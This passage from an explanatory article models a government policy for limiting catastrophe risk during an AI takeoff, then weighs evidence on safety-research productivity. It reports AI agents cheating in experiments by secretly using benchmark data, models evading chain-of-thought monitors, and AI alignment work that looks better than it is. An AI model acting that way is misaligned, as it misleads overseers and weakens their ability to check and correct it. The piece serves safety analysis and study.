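At a productivity of 0.69, the first year adds 1.96 to S and the next 18 months add 2.78, totaling 4.74. That is 0.69 more than the minimum calculation required, because step hazard doubles the danger at the end and protecting against twice the hazard takes another ln 2 of knowledge. (The two 0.69s are a coincidence.) For productivities between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether any policy works.

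The policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe at a productivity of 0.69 and 2 percent at 1. But customers get no AI services until month 30, so they lose 13 percent of the value they would otherwise receive over five years. If a government could be sure that productivity was at least 1, a version with less safety research would be enough to meet both promises. Developers would spend only 7.5 months on safety alone, and customers would lose 4.1 percent of the value. The chance of catastrophe at a productivity of 1 would then be 8 percent instead of 2.

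Other inputs change what the government can promise:

| Change to the scenario | No rule works below | Gan's policy works from |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Safety yield triples by the end | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Half of knowledge carries over | 0.49 | 1.07 |
| Full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months | 0.50 | 0.59 |

If half the knowledge becomes outdated, the policy works only if research is more productive than the scenario assumes. Another policy might do better, since the minimum is only 0.49, but Gan doesn't identify one. In the 36-month takeoff, the policy works at a lower productivity, but customers wait until month 48 and lose 43 percent of five-year value.

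Lowering the full-speed risk to 25, 10 or 5 percent changes neither 0.57 nor 0.69, because Gan tightens the limit in proportion. If the government kept the limit at 0.0492 while the full-speed risk was 25 percent, the final system would exceed it by a factor of only about 12. Repeating the four steps then gives a minimum productivity of 0.35.

Staying within a monthly hazard limit doesn't guarantee a low total risk. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months gives a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed. Gan's policy has a much lower total risk because the hazard stays far below the limit for most of the takeoff. A government that cares about the total would do better to limit H directly.

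### What researchers have measured

The yield can reverse the verdict, and it determines which promises a government can keep. However, the best evidence about safety research is measured in different units.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do some of this research. The agents tried to fix ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and vulnerability to jailbreaks. For each problem, they searched the literature, proposed a training method and trained a small open model for about half an hour. They then spent up to 48 hours improving the method based on the model's benchmark scores.

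Each method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven problems for which experienced human researchers had proposed ideas, the best AI method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours.

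The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their methods and the humans couldn't. The best AI result was also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, which makes it look better than it is. Even so, the experiment suggests that AI can speed up safety research where researchers have a good test for the problem. That is some reason to expect the yield to rise as AI improves.

A score on these deception benchmarks doesn't give a value for the yield, because nobody knows how much catastrophe hazard comes from each problem. If the kind of deception they measure accounted for a tenth of all later hazard, and a new method removed 60 percent of that tenth, total hazard would fall by 6 percent, about as much as three weeks of research at the fitted yield. If the deception that matters most came from systems trying to defeat the test, the same score might correspond to almost no reduction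 in hazard.

The speed of the experiment doesn't solve this problem. Agents that find a good method in six hours may not find an equally good one in the next six, so we can't estimate a month's progress by multiplying their results.

AIs doing alignment research could also produce work that looks better than it is. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of this research are hard to check, so even without trying to sabotage the work, AIs could make systematic errors that neither people nor other AIs notice. Developers would then believe they had aligned the next system when they hadn't. Anyone who bases an estimate of the yield on completed research would count the flawed work as protection.

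Chen and colleagues chose problems with clear benchmarks partly to avoid this. They also monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4 percent in which they detected cheating, such as secretly using benchmark data. These safeguards make the scores more trustworthy, but they are hardest to apply to research without good benchmarks.

Evidence from a frontier model is mixed. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its safety overview of the model reports that models of this class could evade monitors that read their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the overview also reports that the model's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6's.

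Monitoring became less reliable, which may mean this safety method loses value as systems get stronger. However, the findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and the company thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need less reasoning. OpenAI also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The results therefore don't show whether total hazard rose or fell, let alone how much a month of research changed it.

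Researchers could better estimate the yield by testing the same strong model with safety methods from two dates. One team would train and monitor it using only methods available in January, and another would use those available in July. Testers who didn't know which version was which would then try to make both fail dangerously. If the July version failed about 40 percent less often, that would match the fitted yield, provided failures in the test were a good guide to catastrophe hazard.

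The result would have to be fairly precise to support Gan's two promises. A productivity of 0.57 corresponds to a fall of about 26 percent over six months, and 0.69 to about 30 percent. Repeating the test on a stronger model with the same two sets of methods would show how much of the improvement carried over. Neither test would catch failures that the model hid from the testers.
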